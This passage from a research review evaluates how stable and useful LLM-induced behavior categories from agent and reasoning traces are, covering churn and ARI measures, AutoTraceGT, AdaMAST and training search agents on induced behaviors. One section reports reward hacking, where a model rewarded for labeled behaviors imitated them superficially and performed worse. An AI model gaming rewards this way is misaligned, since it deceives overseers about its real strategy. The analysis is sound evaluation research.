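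Some developers may already do something similar in private. The research organization Transluce reports that users of Docent, its tool for searching and clustering traces, monitor reinforcement-learning runs for unwanted behavior. Researchers outside those teams have less data to work with. Zhao and colleagues, for example, excluded runs from intermediate checkpoints from their collection because they wanted to compare finished models.

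## What happens when the induction is repeated

If someone repeated Yan and colleagues' analysis of the Diplomacy run, they might find the imperial persona as the same theme, find it split into "royal titles" and "references to Napoleon", or not find it at all. This matters because researchers count how often each category occurs and compare the counts. Two studies that both report a rise in "verification" agree only if the word covers the same kind of segment in each. A category that appears in only one of five inductions is a weak basis for claims about a model.

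### What can differ between two runs

The simplest test changes nothing on purpose. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, gave eight language models the same 100 customer-support records and asked each model the same three questions ten times, for example about the top five reasons for feedback. They matched the themes in each pair of answers by the similarity of their names and calculated

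$$\text{churn} = 1 - \frac{2M}{K_1 + K_2}$$

where $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the numbers of themes in the two answers and $M$ is the number that match. If each answer has five themes and two of them match, churn is 0.6. The averages for the eight models ranged from 0.62 to 0.88, so most of the themes changed from one run to the next.

The answers were short ranked lists, so two runs could find the same themes but report different ones. Measured churn also depends on how similar two names must be to count as a match. In a second test with one of the models, Claude Fable 5, churn was 0.36 with a lenient threshold, 0.55 with the standard one and 0.81 with a strict one. Even with the lenient threshold, about a third of the themes changed between runs that used the same records and prompt.

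The variation in this test came from the models' random choice of words. Bagal and colleagues point out that hosted models can vary even under settings meant to prevent it. An induction from traces has several more sources of variation, which could affect the categories for the Harnby trace and others like it:

| Source of variation | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Random sampling by the analyst model | Step 4 becomes "self-correction" in one run and "doubts its estimate" in another |
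| Which traces the run draws | No search fails in one sample, so "rewords a failed search" never becomes a category |
| Order of the traces | An early category for doubts absorbs later corrections, or the reverse |
| Prompt | A request for failures yields "wrong base year", and a request for strategies yields "checks the divisor" |
| Analyst model | One model writes a few broad categories and another writes many narrow ones |
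| Embedding model | Corrections lie closer to code calls than to remarks of doubt, so different segments merge |
| Number of clusters | Checks and corrections share a cluster when there are five and separate when there are ten |

Rare behaviors are often the main reason for inducing categories, but they are the least likely to reappear when the induction is repeated on a new sample of traces. Suppose a behavior occurs in one trace out of 100. A run that reads 120 traces, about as many as AutoTraceGT read for one of its web-browsing codebooks, will miss it with probability $0.99^{120} \approx 0.30$. In 42 percent of pairs of such runs, one will find the behavior and the other will miss it, even if the analyst model never makes a mistake.

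More calls to a language model mean more opportunities for random variation. Bagal and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 analyze 1,000 records, either in one call or in ten batches followed by a call that combined the results. Churn was 0.77 with one call and 0.84 with eleven. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026), a study of taxonomies for software engineering, found that a method based on clustering embeddings gave more stable results over five runs, partly because it made fewer calls, according to the study. This kind of stability can have a drawback, since Dar's clusters of embedded steps tended to follow subject matter.

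### Names, definitions and segments

Two runs can both produce a category called "verification" but define it differently. One definition covers any statement that a result is right, while the other requires a new calculation, so "Yes, about 22 percent" belongs to the category only under the first. Categories with different names, such as "verification" and "checks own work", can also have equivalent definitions and contain the same segments. Even when the definitions are identical, the analyst model may apply them differently each time.

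Some stability tests compare only the category names. *From Images to Tasks* (2026), a study of how people use language models with images, induced a taxonomy three times with a limit of 10 categories and three times with a limit of 20. To measure convergence during an induction, the researchers counted the letters that would have to change to turn one version's labels into the next version's. By that measure, "Planning" is close to "Scanning" and far from "Strategizing". They first unified labels with the same meaning, such as "Visual Recognition" and "Recognition", which helps with synonyms but doesn't show whether a category kept its definition.

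*SFT-TA* (2025) measures the "dependability" of thematic analysis, in which an analyst groups interview passages into themes. It compares the themes from five independent runs. This is closer to a test of meaning, but similar themes can still contain different passages. For researchers who want to count behaviors, how segments are assigned matters most because it determines the counts.

Suppose two runs each sort the same ten segments into two groups of five:

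| | Run 2, group X | Run 2, group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1, group A | 4 | 1 |
| Run 1, group B | 1 | 4 |

If A corresponds to X and B to Y, the runs agree on eight segments, or 80 percent. That sounds good, but two groups of five can never do worse than 60 percent, because an analyst can always choose the better of the two ways to pair them. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) avoids the pairing of groups by looking at pairs of segments, and it corrects for chance:

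$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\binom{n_{ij}}{2} - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2} + \sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}\right] - E}, \qquad E = \frac{\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}\,\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of segments in group $i$ of run 1 and group $j$ of run 2, $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the group sizes, and $n$ is the total. Ten segments form 45 pairs. Each run puts 20 of these pairs together, and 12 pairs are together in both runs. Chance alone would give $E = 20 \times 20 / 45 \approx 8.9$, so

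$$\text{ARI} = \frac{12 - 8.9}{20 - 8.9} \approx 0.28$$

An adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree no better than chance. The value is low here partly because ARI compares pairs of segments, and moving a single segment separates it from four others. Cohen's kappa for the same table, with the groups paired, would be 0.60, so the two measures need different thresholds for good agreement.

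*AgentGrad* (2026), which presents a method for improving the prompts of multi-agent systems, uses this index to compare five runs in which a language model clustered the same feedback. The ARI was 0.515 on one benchmark and 0.412 on another, which the paper correctly describes as above chance. But with ten equal groups and evenly spread disagreements, 0.412 would mean that about a third of the items changed groups between runs.

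### AutoTraceGT's repeat runs

Lu and colleagues have published the most extensive repeat tests on agent traces. They ran AutoTraceGT in 12 configurations, pairing each of three datasets (customer service, web browsing and software engineering) with each of four analyst models. They ran each configuration three times on separate sets of traces, so both the traces and the model's random sampling vary between runs.

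Codebooks from the same configuration had an average cosine similarity of 0.923. The 594 pairs from different configurations had a median similarity of 0.791 and ranged from 0.57 to 0.94. Lu and colleagues set their threshold for high reproducibility at 0.901, the value that only 5 percent of these pairs exceeded. The average similarity within each of the 12 configurations was above that threshold. When they also varied the number of traces, which gave 20 groups of runs, every group's average was still above it.

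A threshold taken from the data is better than an arbitrary one. This one may even be rather strict, because 162 of the 594 pairs came from the same dataset and differed only in the analyst model. These pairs might account for the values up to 0.94, which would be a good sign for stability. The significance test's *p*-value, below $10^{-20}$, is less informative than it looks, because the test treats the pairs as independent even though every codebook appears in 35 of them. Bagal and colleagues handle this problem better by resampling or leaving out whole runs.

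Changing the prompt or the order of the household-task traces made little difference, with similarities of 0.932 and 0.929. Lu and colleagues also tried smaller batches and other randomness settings and found the results robust, but they give no figures for these tests.

Different analyst models wrote more similar codebooks for the same dataset than a single model wrote for different datasets. This held for all three datasets. The opposite would be true if a model wrote much the same categories whatever it read, so the traces have a real influence on the codebooks.

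However, all four analyst models came from OpenAI. The only test with another company's model used Google's Gemini-3-Flash. Its runs stopped after a median of four batches and produced codebooks about half the size of GPT-5-mini's. Lu and colleagues do not report how similar Gemini's categories were to the others, so the test shows that AutoTraceGT works with another company's model but not that it finds the same behaviors.

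### What an average can hide

Lu and colleagues call their measure a codebook-centroid metric. For each codebook $C$ it averages the embeddings of all the categories, then takes the cosine similarity of the two averages:

$$\bar{\mathbf{e}}_C = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\mathbf{e}_c, \qquad \text{sim}(C, C') = \cos(\bar{\mathbf{e}}_C, \bar{\mathbf{e}}_{C'})$$

Codebooks from different configurations score around 0.79, so only the narrow range between that and 1 is useful. Rescaling the scores so that 0.791 becomes 0 and identical codebooks score 1 lowers the average for repeat runs from 0.923 to 0.63.

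A more serious problem is that averages can be similar even when the categories are not. Suppose that two codebooks have $n$ categories each and none in common, and that any two different categories have a similarity of $\rho$, simply because they all describe agents doing the same kind of task. Then

$$\text{sim}(C, C') = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With 20 categories and $\rho = 0.4$, this is 0.93. Real codebooks are less uniform, and it would be surprising if repeat runs had no categories in common. But a similarity of 0.923 does not rule that out, because much of that similarity may come from the shared subject.

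The test of the merge instruction shows the same weakness in practice. When Lu and colleagues stopped favoring merges, the codebook grew from 20 to 26 categories, yet its similarity to the original was 0.957, higher than the average for plain repeats. They take this as evidence that the instruction doesn't determine the result. That is fair for the general content, but anyone counting behaviors would have six more categories, and at least some of the counts would presumably change.

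Matching the categories one by one is a stricter test. Bagal and colleagues did this with text-embedding-3-large, the embedding model Lu and colleagues used in their prompt test, and found far less stability. A high average could therefore occur together with a high turnover of categories. Bagal and colleagues' data and short lists were different, so AutoTraceGT's categories aren't necessarily as unstable.

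Venhoff and colleagues also matched categories one to one when they compared five trainings of their small autoencoder. They counted two features as a match if their similarity exceeded 0.7. Ninety-three percent of features matched, and the average similarity was 0.886. They contrast this with earlier work on large autoencoders, where only about 30 percent matched. Their autoencoder had just 15 features, which probably helped. All five trainings used the same data, so the comparison tests the effect of different random starts but not of different traces.

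Chen and colleagues generated LOT's taxonomies from five random seeds and report that the taxonomies converged on a similar set of features after enough iterations. This is somewhat surprising because LOT can stop as soon as it finds any set of differences that separates two models. They used the same analyst model throughout and acknowledge that its influence is underexplored.

### Comparing the same segments

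*Position* (2025), a paper on analyzing clinical transcripts with language models, recommends rerunning the analysis with new random seeds or resampled data and calculating the ARI on the assignments. It also suggests matching themes by the excerpts they share. AutoTraceGT keeps the information needed for this, since each code comes with step numbers and a quotation.

AutoTraceGT's repeat runs are hard to compare directly because they read separate traces and so have no segments in common. *Clustering Stability* (von Luxburg, 2010), an overview of the theory, describes how to compare groupings of different data by extending each one to the other's items, for example by assigning every new item to the nearest cluster center. Similarly, an analyst model could apply the codebooks from two runs to a new set of traces with fixed segments.

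Applying a codebook also adds variation. *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026) had language models label text ten times with each prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human labels (kappa) ranged from 0.363 to 0.468 across runs with the same prompt. The analyst model should therefore apply each codebook at least twice. If two applications of the same codebook have an ARI of only 0.6, an ARI of 0.55 between two codebooks would mean that repeating the induction added little instability.

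For AutoTraceGT, this would show how segments were reassigned when the number of categories rose from 20 to 26. If the six additional categories neatly split a few old ones, a researcher could add the counts back together. If they instead contain some segments from many old categories, the counts would not be comparable. The ARI falls in both cases, so the full table of assignments is worth publishing too.

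Measuring the stability of each category separately would be even more useful. "Runs the tests" might contain nearly the same segments after every induction, while the contents of "edits on a hunch" change each time. A researcher could then rely on the count for "runs the tests" and treat the other with caution. Zhao and colleagues' split-half filter does something similar for features of traces, but it uses action labels from a predefined taxonomy.

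### Agreement within one codebook

AdaMAST's agreement gate requires four language models applying the same finished codebook to reach an average kappa of at least 0.75 on its three broad headings. This doesn't test stability, because two inductions could produce quite different codebooks that both pass. The models could even disagree about many of the individual codes in a codebook that passes.

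Without this test, the low overlap between codebooks from different domains is also hard to interpret. Their average Jaccard index is 0.14, about what two lists of 20 codes would have if they shared five. This shows adaptation to the domain only if codebooks from repeated inductions within a domain overlap considerably more.

Cemri and colleagues do not report this comparison, even in their appendix. The closest figures they give are the lengths of the lists. Inductions from 5, 10, 20 and 40 traces of TheoremQA, a mathematics benchmark, gave 13, 17, 16 and 21 codes. Three random seeds gave 14 or 15 codes each, but lists of the same length can contain entirely different codes. In all three seeds, a few codes accounted for most of the failures, but this was also true in other domains, so it is not evidence that the seeds produced the same codes.

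AdaMAST's codes differ somewhat between domains by design, because one of its headings requires failures specific to the subject matter. A code for violating a physical law, for example, is unlikely to appear in a reading-comprehension benchmark. But the system-level codes for a set of science questions and a simulated marketplace were identical. The two domains may have the same general failures, or the analyst model may have made the same suggestions twice, since it suggests likely system-level failures before it looks for evidence.

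### Stable and still wrong

In clustering theory, instability is the expected distance between two groupings made from different samples $S_n$ and $S'_n$ of the same size:

$$\text{Instab}(K, n) = \mathbb{E}\left[d\big(\mathcal{C}_K(S_n),\, \mathcal{C}_K(S'_n)\big)\right]$$

$\mathcal{C}_K$ is a grouping into $K$ clusters, and $d$ can be the share of items on which two groupings disagree under the best pairing of their groups, which was 0.2 in the ten-segment example. Von Luxburg explains that if an idealized version of k-means always finds the best solution, and there is only one, instability approaches zero as the sample grows, whether or not $K$ is the right number of clusters.

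Suppose a model's steps fall into three natural groups: rereading the table, rerunning the code and abandoning the method. The two kinds of checking have similar embeddings, and an analyst asks for two clusters. Idealized k-means will merge the checks every time. The result is perfectly stable, but a researcher can't use it to learn which kind of check works. If the embeddings differed most by whether a step contained "Wait", k-means would sort the steps by wording just as reliably.

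Ordinary k-means starts from random centers and can get stuck in a suboptimal solution, which makes stability more informative. If there are two well-separated groups and $K$ is 3, the algorithm has to split one of them. With a suitable way of choosing the starting centers, it splits each group in about half of the runs, so repeated runs disagree. Too many clusters therefore tend to cause instability, while too few can give stable or unstable results.

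These results apply to k-means with a small number of compact clusters. There seems to be no comparable theory for a language model that writes its own categories, but the same practical advice probably applies, which is to treat instability as stronger evidence against a taxonomy than stability is for it. Von Luxburg also notes that instability grows with the number of clusters even in unstructured data, so a codebook with 20 categories should not have to meet the same stability standard as one with six.

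According to *Moving Past Single Metrics* (2025), a study of clustering short texts, a stable cluster of texts may be coherent without being meaningful or useful, so people usually still have to read it. The paper contrasts this with biological measurements, where a stable cluster of cells is likely to correspond to a real cell type.

Language models can also be consistently wrong because they learn from much of the same text and may pick up the same misreadings. Suppose two analyst models choose between two possible labels for each segment, and each model is correct on 80 percent of segments. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68 percent of the segments, and 94 percent of those shared labels are correct. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every segment, but only 80 percent of the shared labels are correct.

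Cemri and colleagues' experiment with TRAIL gives an idea of how much this matters. They replaced their panel of four different models with four copies of GPT-5.4 and compared both panels with the expert labels:

| Panel members who must agree | Kappa with experts, four different models | Kappa with experts, four copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.682 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.630 |
| 3 | 0.307 | 0.563 |

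Requiring a second vote changed almost nothing for the copies, presumably because they usually gave the same answer. Their agreement would therefore have been weak evidence that a label was correct. The copies were still at least as accurate overall as the mixed panel, since they did better under the stricter rules.

Repeating the induction may also repeat its errors. If GPT-5-mini consistently misreads "Wait", other OpenAI models may too, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out biases that leading models share. Using models from several companies would help, but removing "Wait" and checking whether the label changes would be a more direct test.

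### Freezing a codebook or inducing a new one

One solution to unstable induction is to do it once and keep the codebook. Bagal and colleagues tested a system that stores a fixed taxonomy and a label for every record. With the same model and 1,000 records, its churn was 0.10, compared with 0.77 for a model that grouped the records anew each time. Themes that appeared in two answers always had identical counts, as expected with stored labels. Bagal and colleagues caution that this consistency doesn't make the answers correct, and that rebuilding the taxonomy might bring the instability back.

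A frozen codebook also becomes outdated. One induced from the first few batches of the Diplomacy run would probably have had no category for an imperial persona that became prominent only at step 13. Dar warns about this in Taxi, which assigns new steps to the clusters of an existing taxonomy. Assignment by proximity to a cluster center always produces a category, so a new behavior can be recorded as an old one. Taxi's decision models can answer "none of these", and a growing share of such answers would be a useful sign that behavior has changed.

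Cemri and colleagues revise the codebook as the system changes. In one long experiment on olympiad mathematics problems, AdaMAST began with 36 codes, revised them three times and ended with 16. In 32 recorded first revisions, the typical codebook lost about 5 percent of its codes, but one lost 71 percent. Revision keeps the codes relevant to current failures, but it makes counts from different dates hard to compare. To compare four finished systems, Cemri and colleagues applied a single fixed codebook to all of them.

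Comparing dates properly requires applying both codebooks to both sets of traces. Taxi allows this because it keeps versions of the data separate from versions of the taxonomy. With invented figures for the share of segments labeled "verification", the result might be:

| | Old codebook | New codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Early traces | 20% | 31% |
| Late traces | 22% | 34% |

A researcher who used the current codebook for each measurement would report a rise from 20 to 34 percent. If the same codebook is used throughout, whichever one it is, the rise is only two or three percentage points. The rest comes from the new definition.

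The table cannot show why the new codebook differs from the old one. The model's behavior may have changed, or a second induction from the early traces might also have produced the new definition. To tell which explanation is right, the researcher has to induce more than one codebook from each period's traces. If codebooks from the same period differ as much as codebooks from different periods, the new categories are not evidence that the behavior changed.

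## Using induced categories to change what models do

A behavior can predict success without causing it, because an easy question or a strong model may produce both. Researchers can test for a cause by intervening. If "checks the divisor" names a real strategy, a model made to check the divisor should solve more problems like the Harnby one. Researchers then estimate $P(\text{correct} \mid \text{do}(c))$, the success rate when they make behavior $c$ occur, instead of $P(\text{correct} \mid c)$, the success rate in traces where it occurs on its own.

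A better result is still not proof. Suppose a researcher adds "Check which year your percentage divides by" to the prompt and accuracy rises. The category may deserve the credit, but there are other explanations, and each needs its own control:

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The model had a second attempt | A second attempt with no instruction |
| Any added instruction makes the model more careful | An equally long instruction with arbitrary categories |
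| Any list of mistakes prompts a review | A general list that nobody induced from these traces |
| The training examples came from a stronger model or were longer | Examples of the same origin and length without the behavior |

The experiment that put induced behaviors in a Diplomacy prompt had none of these controls, but Venhoff and colleagues also steered activations with randomly chosen categories as a comparison.

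### Prompting for the best strategy

Lee and colleagues used the CoT Encyclopedia to choose a reasoning strategy and prompt a model to follow it. For each dimension's two patterns, they calculated how often responses were correct, averaged over three reasoning models. "Broad", "top-down" and "immediate" responses tended to be correct more often. They then had each model retry the questions it had answered wrongly, with a prompt describing the better pattern on every dimension. When the prompt described the same patterns for every question, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 72.7 to 79.1 percent.

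A second version chooses the patterns separately for each question. This is feasible because models tend to use similar strategies on similar questions ($R^2 = 0.405$). Lee and colleagues trained a classifier for each dimension on questions the model had answered correctly, then applied the classifiers to questions the model had answered wrongly. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose 8.3 points to 81.0 percent, the largest gain on the five benchmarks they report, where the smallest was 2.5 points. The classifiers scored 70 to 84 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and did nearly as well on a benchmark absent from their training data.

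Retrying only the wrong answers makes these gains look larger than a user would see. If a model gets a share $a$ of questions right at first and corrects a share $r$ of the rest, then

$$\text{final accuracy} = a + (1 - a)\,r$$

This can't be lower than $a$, even if the instruction is useless. A model that solves a question 60 percent of the time will correct 60 percent of its failures on that question just by trying again. A user doesn't know which answers are wrong, so they would have to add the instruction to every question, which could turn some correct answers into wrong ones.

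Lee and colleagues also report the share of first-attempt failures that each kind of retry corrected. The ranges cover three problem-solving benchmarks and two safety benchmarks, where a failure is an unsafe response.

| Instruction on the retry | First failures corrected (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.1–46.7 |
| Poor patterns | 11.5–37.8 |
| Random patterns | 12.5–46.8 |
| Best patterns for the benchmark | 14.3–64.2 |
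| Predicted best patterns for the question | 17.5–68.5 |

A retry without instructions corrected at least a tenth of the failures on every benchmark. The description of the experiment doesn't make clear whether the 72.7 percent accuracy on GPQA-Diamond is for the first attempt or already includes a plain retry. If it is for the first attempt, a plain retry alone would have raised it to at least 75.5 percent, accounting for more than two fifths of the improvement to 79.1 percent. If it already includes a plain retry, all of the improvement came from the instructions.

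Random patterns did about as well as no instruction, so simply adding an instruction explains little. The best patterns did better than random ones at both ends of the range, which is evidence that their content matters. However, the effect was largest on the safety benchmarks, where the dimensions include "benevolent or malicious" and "preventive or risk-engaging". Telling a model to reason benevolently is almost the same as telling it to be safe, so safer answers aren't evidence that the researchers have discovered a strategy.

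The prompt prescribes all six patterns at once, so it is also hard to tell which one helped. Some make little sense as advice. For example, the definition of "immediate" calls for asking comprehensive questions at the beginning, but the model has nobody to ask. The model may also ignore such advice while it reasons. Chen and colleagues told several open models to begin their reasoning with a particular sentence, and QwQ-32B, one of the three models in the CoT Encyclopedia experiments, typically put it at the start of the final answer instead. Adopting a general approach may be easier than placing a sentence, but labeling the retried responses would help show whether their patterns changed.

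### Editing a summary of the reasoning

Because prompting failed this test with nearly all of their models, Chen and colleagues changed the traces themselves. They worked with four small Qwen3 models on GPQA-Diamond and used the features that LOT had found when comparing each with Qwen3-32B, the largest model. The procedure has four steps:

1. The small model summarizes its own trace paragraph by paragraph, which gives a list of steps. Some traces are too long for it to edit directly.
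2. It adds or removes steps according to a guideline. The guideline recommends features with an odds ratio above 1, which go with correct answers, and warns against features with a ratio below 1.
3. It expands the edited list into a full trace again, one step at a time.
4. It answers the question with the new trace in place of its own reasoning.

Accuracy improved by 3.3 to 5.7 percent for the 0.6B, 4B and 8B models, averaged over ten runs. As a control, the models also expanded their summaries without editing them, and the edited versions did significantly better. Summarizing damaged Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning so much that its edited traces did worse than the originals, though they still did better than the unedited expansions.

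The control rules out summarizing and rewriting alone as the cause of the improvement, but editing may have helped regardless of which features the guideline listed. A model told to go through its own steps again and make a correct answer more likely may notice a mistake. A guideline with random features, or with the same features and reversed recommendations, would have tested this. The odds ratios also came from GPQA-Diamond, so the guideline may partly fit that benchmark.

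Chen and colleagues describe the intervention as aligning the small models' style with that of the largest, but this is only roughly accurate. The guideline is based on the odds ratios rather than the largest model's habits. The two mostly agree, but the largest model tends to draw molecules in text, and the guideline would steer Qwen3-8B away from doing so.

### Training on behaviors extracted from search agents

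A researcher can also train a model to show an induced behavior. Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025), in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, did this for agents that search the web. They selected 500 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B had not. An analyst model compared the two traces for each question, extracted the behaviors that seemed to explain the success, and merged them into four:

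- Information verification: checking a result against several sources and citing evidence
- Authority evaluation: noticing conflicts between sources and preferring the more reliable one
- Adaptive search: changing the search strategy in response to earlier results
- Error recovery: recognizing and correcting an earlier mistake

The first and last resemble the verification and backtracking that Gandhi and colleagues describe, while authority evaluation is specific to search. Every successful trace came from Gemini and every failed one from Qwen, so the analyst model may have identified habits of Gemini that are unrelated to success. The training experiment was a way to test this.

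Jin and colleagues fine-tuned small models on Gemini traces that showed all four behaviors, then used ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. They compared this with other ways of selecting traces from the same collection, using 20,000 steps in each case. The scores are averages over three web benchmarks after reinforcement learning.

| Traces for fine-tuning | Average steps per trace | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B (%) |
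|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.9 | 14.5 |
| Random selection | 4.6 | 18.4 | 17.2 |
| Correct answers | 3.9 | 20.0 | 17.4 |
| All four behaviors | 6.8 | 22.3 | 19.9 |
| All four behaviors, correct answers | 5.9 | 23.6 | – |
| All four behaviors, wrong answers | 7.6 | 23.5 | – |

(For Llama trained on correct answers, the paper prints an average of 13.3, but the three scores behind it average 17.4.)

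Selecting for the behaviors worked better than selecting for correct answers. The last two rows control for correctness, and the difference between them is negligible, as it was in Gandhi and colleagues' number game. Both subsets also scored higher than their mixture, which suggests that chance can move these scores by about a point.

This control shows that the correctness of the answers in the examples hardly matters, but it does not show that the four behaviors matter. Traces with all four behaviors are longer, and those with wrong answers are the longest, nearly twice as long as the traces selected for correctness. After fine-tuning on them, the model took more steps and searched more. It may have learned mainly to keep searching, which would help it find answers even if it had not learned to judge a source's authority. Testing whether the behaviors matter would require equally long traces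 that lack some of them. The closest experiment used 10,000 steps from traces selected only for information verification. Qwen then scored 17.4 percent, compared with 19.7 percent for the same amount of data with all four behaviors, but the paper does not report whether the two sets of traces were equally long.

Jin and colleagues also tried rewarding the behaviors directly. During reinforcement learning, a trace earned an extra 0.1 for each of the four that a language model found in it:

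$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + 0.1 \times N$$

The behaviors became much more common. Authority evaluation, for example, rose from 18 to 51 percent of traces, whereas it had fallen to 10 percent under the ordinary reward. Yet the model performed worse than with the ordinary reward. On GAIA, it scored 7.8 percent, compared with 11.7 or 16.3 percent (the paper gives both figures). Jin and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which the model imitates the behaviors superficially.

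This is one of the clearest demonstrations that text can earn a behavior's label without the model using the strategy the label describes. The same four definitions helped when used to select examples from a capable model, but did harm when used as a target. The selected examples are whole searches in which a check can change what happens next, while using the definitions as a target rewards any text that the judge accepts as a check.

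### Failure codes as a checklist

AdaMAST's induced codes describe failures, so an agent can use them as a list of things to avoid. Cemri and colleagues tested this on 50 software-repair tasks with SWE-agent running on GPT-5. The agent had to review its work after exploring the code, after its first edits, and before submitting. In one condition it wrote a free-text critique (a method called Reflexion), in another it checked its work against the 14 fixed failure modes of MAST, and in a third it used 30 induced codes. The rest of the setup was identical.

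| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No review | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Free-text critique | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Fixed MAST list | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Induced codes | 35 of 50 (70%) |

The induced codes therefore beat the fixed list by one task. Each condition had only one run, so even the five-task lead over free text is uncertain. In the most favorable case, the agent with induced codes solved every task the free-text agent did and five more, which would still give a *p*-value of 0.06 in an exact test. The advantage over no review is better supported, but it reflects the combined effect of pausing, reviewing and having a list.

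The induced codes also had an advantage over MAST because they came from SWE-agent's traces on the same 50-task benchmark. They could seem to describe failure better partly because they fit these particular tasks.

Claude Code, another coding agent, attempted the 50 tasks three times in each condition, using Claude Haiku 4.5. It succeeded in 96 of 150 attempts without a list, 101 with MAST and 106 with 32 induced codes. With the induced codes, it solved five, four and one more tasks than without a list in the three runs. The number of tasks solved in all three runs rose only from 27 to 28, which is weak support for Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that the codes turn occasional successes into reliable ones.

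They also argue that the improvement is specific to the induced codes, because verification failures became rarer. A judge model used the induced codebook to label the traces from the first run, without knowing which list the agent had used. "Ignored import or syntax errors" fell from four cases without a list to one with either the induced codes or MAST. The judge found 51 failures in total without a list, 48 with the induced codes and 36 with MAST. If warnings about these particular failures had helped the agent, we would expect the fewest failures with the induced codes, which named them.

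A third experiment, on 133 questions about office documents, tested the effect of the codes separately from that of the review. Both conditions used the same review and repair procedure, but only one included a list of 15 induced codes. The agent answered 69 questions correctly with the codes and 59 without them (*p* ≈ 0.10). When the scoring allowed numerical errors of up to 5 percent, the difference shrank to one question, so the codes may have helped mainly with exact figures. No condition used a fixed list, so a generic reminder to check units and rounding might have helped as much.

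### Rewriting the agent's program

Cemri and colleagues also used the codes to improve the agents' programs. In a search procedure called AdaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites an agent system's code and keeps versions that score well. The model normally receives a free-text reflection on what went wrong. With AdaMAST, it receives the codes that apply to the failed traces, with quotations as evidence.

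| Benchmark | Test problems | Searches per condition | Free text (%) | Induced codes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-CS (programming) | 132 | 1 | 26.0 | 32.7 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics and physics) | 655 | 1 | 87.9 | 91.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (science questions) | 40 | 2 | 35.0 | 42.5 |
| TheoremQA (mathematics) | 30 | 4 | 60.0 | 65.0 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 30 | 5 | 88.2 | 91.7 |

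The results all agree in direction, which is encouraging. OlympiadBench's 655 problems are enough to measure the two finished programs precisely, but each program came from a single search, and a second search might have produced a better or worse one. The free-text search also ended after 26 rounds, while the search with codes ran for 97 and made its last two big improvements in rounds 69 and 89. A third search, which used the MAST list, reached 89.5 percent.

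A smaller experiment on TheoremQA suggests that expressing the feedback as codes adds little by itself. Averaged over three searches per condition, the programs scored 56.7 percent with induced codes, 61.1 percent with a prose summary of the same diagnosis, and 56.7 percent with raw excerpts from the traces. Cemri and colleagues accept that these differences are within the noise and argue that a codebook is valuable because it can be reused. That is a reasonable practical argument, but it is little evidence that the codes describe real strategies or failures.

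### Swapping in the wrong codebook

A researcher can test whether a codebook's content matters by replacing it with one from an unrelated domain. The advice is still a list of failures that a model induced from traces, but it no longer fits the task. Cemri and colleagues ran this test in two settings.

In the search on MMLU-Pro, programs reached 37.8 percent with the matching codebook, 35.6 percent with one from TheoremQA and 33.3 percent with one from competitive programming. This is the expected order, but with 40 problems the gaps are one or two problems.

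The other setting was selection. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that agents carry out in a command line, with five recorded attempts at each. A verifier uses failure codes, along with simple counts of features in the trace, to pick the attempt most likely to have succeeded. These are the results for two of the three agents:

| Source of the failure codes | Terminus-2 (%) | Claude Code (%) |
|---|---|---|
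| No selection | 61.8 | 57.5 |
| Fixed MAST list | 68.5 | 69.0 |
| Terminal-Bench traces (matching) | 73.0 | 72.4 |
| Competitive programming traces | 73.0 | 70.1 |
| Olympiad problem traces | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| Science question traces | 71.9 | 72.4 |
| Perfect selection | 77.5 | 80.5 |

For the third agent, ForgeCode, selection with the matching codes raised accuracy from 81.8 to 89.9 percent, the best possible score, but selection with MAST did almost as well, at 88.8 percent.

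The matching codebook beat MAST, a generic list, but its knowledge of terminal tasks can't explain the lead, because codes from olympiad problems did just as well. Cutting the matching codebook from 44 codes to 5 made no difference for Terminus-2. The verifier then relied mostly on counts of signs such as errors and killed processes. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that the selection machinery accounts for most of the gain in this setting.

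Only comparisons that swap one piece of structured advice for another isolate the effect of induced content. The CoT Encyclopedia compares the best patterns with random ones, and AdaMAST compares induced codes with MAST and with another domain's codes. The CoT Encyclopedia comparison favors the induced content, although partly on safety benchmarks where the patterns nearly describe the desired outcome. The AdaMAST comparisons show small advantages or none. The larger gains in LOT, in the search-agent training and over agents without a list could also come from a second look, longer examples or any sensible checklist.

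Most of these experiments are too small to detect the effect they test for. With Claude Code, induced codes led the fixed list by about three percentage points. Detecting a true difference of that size four times out of five would take roughly 3,000 independent runs per condition, compared with the 150 in the study. Running both conditions on the same tasks would reduce that number, but probably not to 150.
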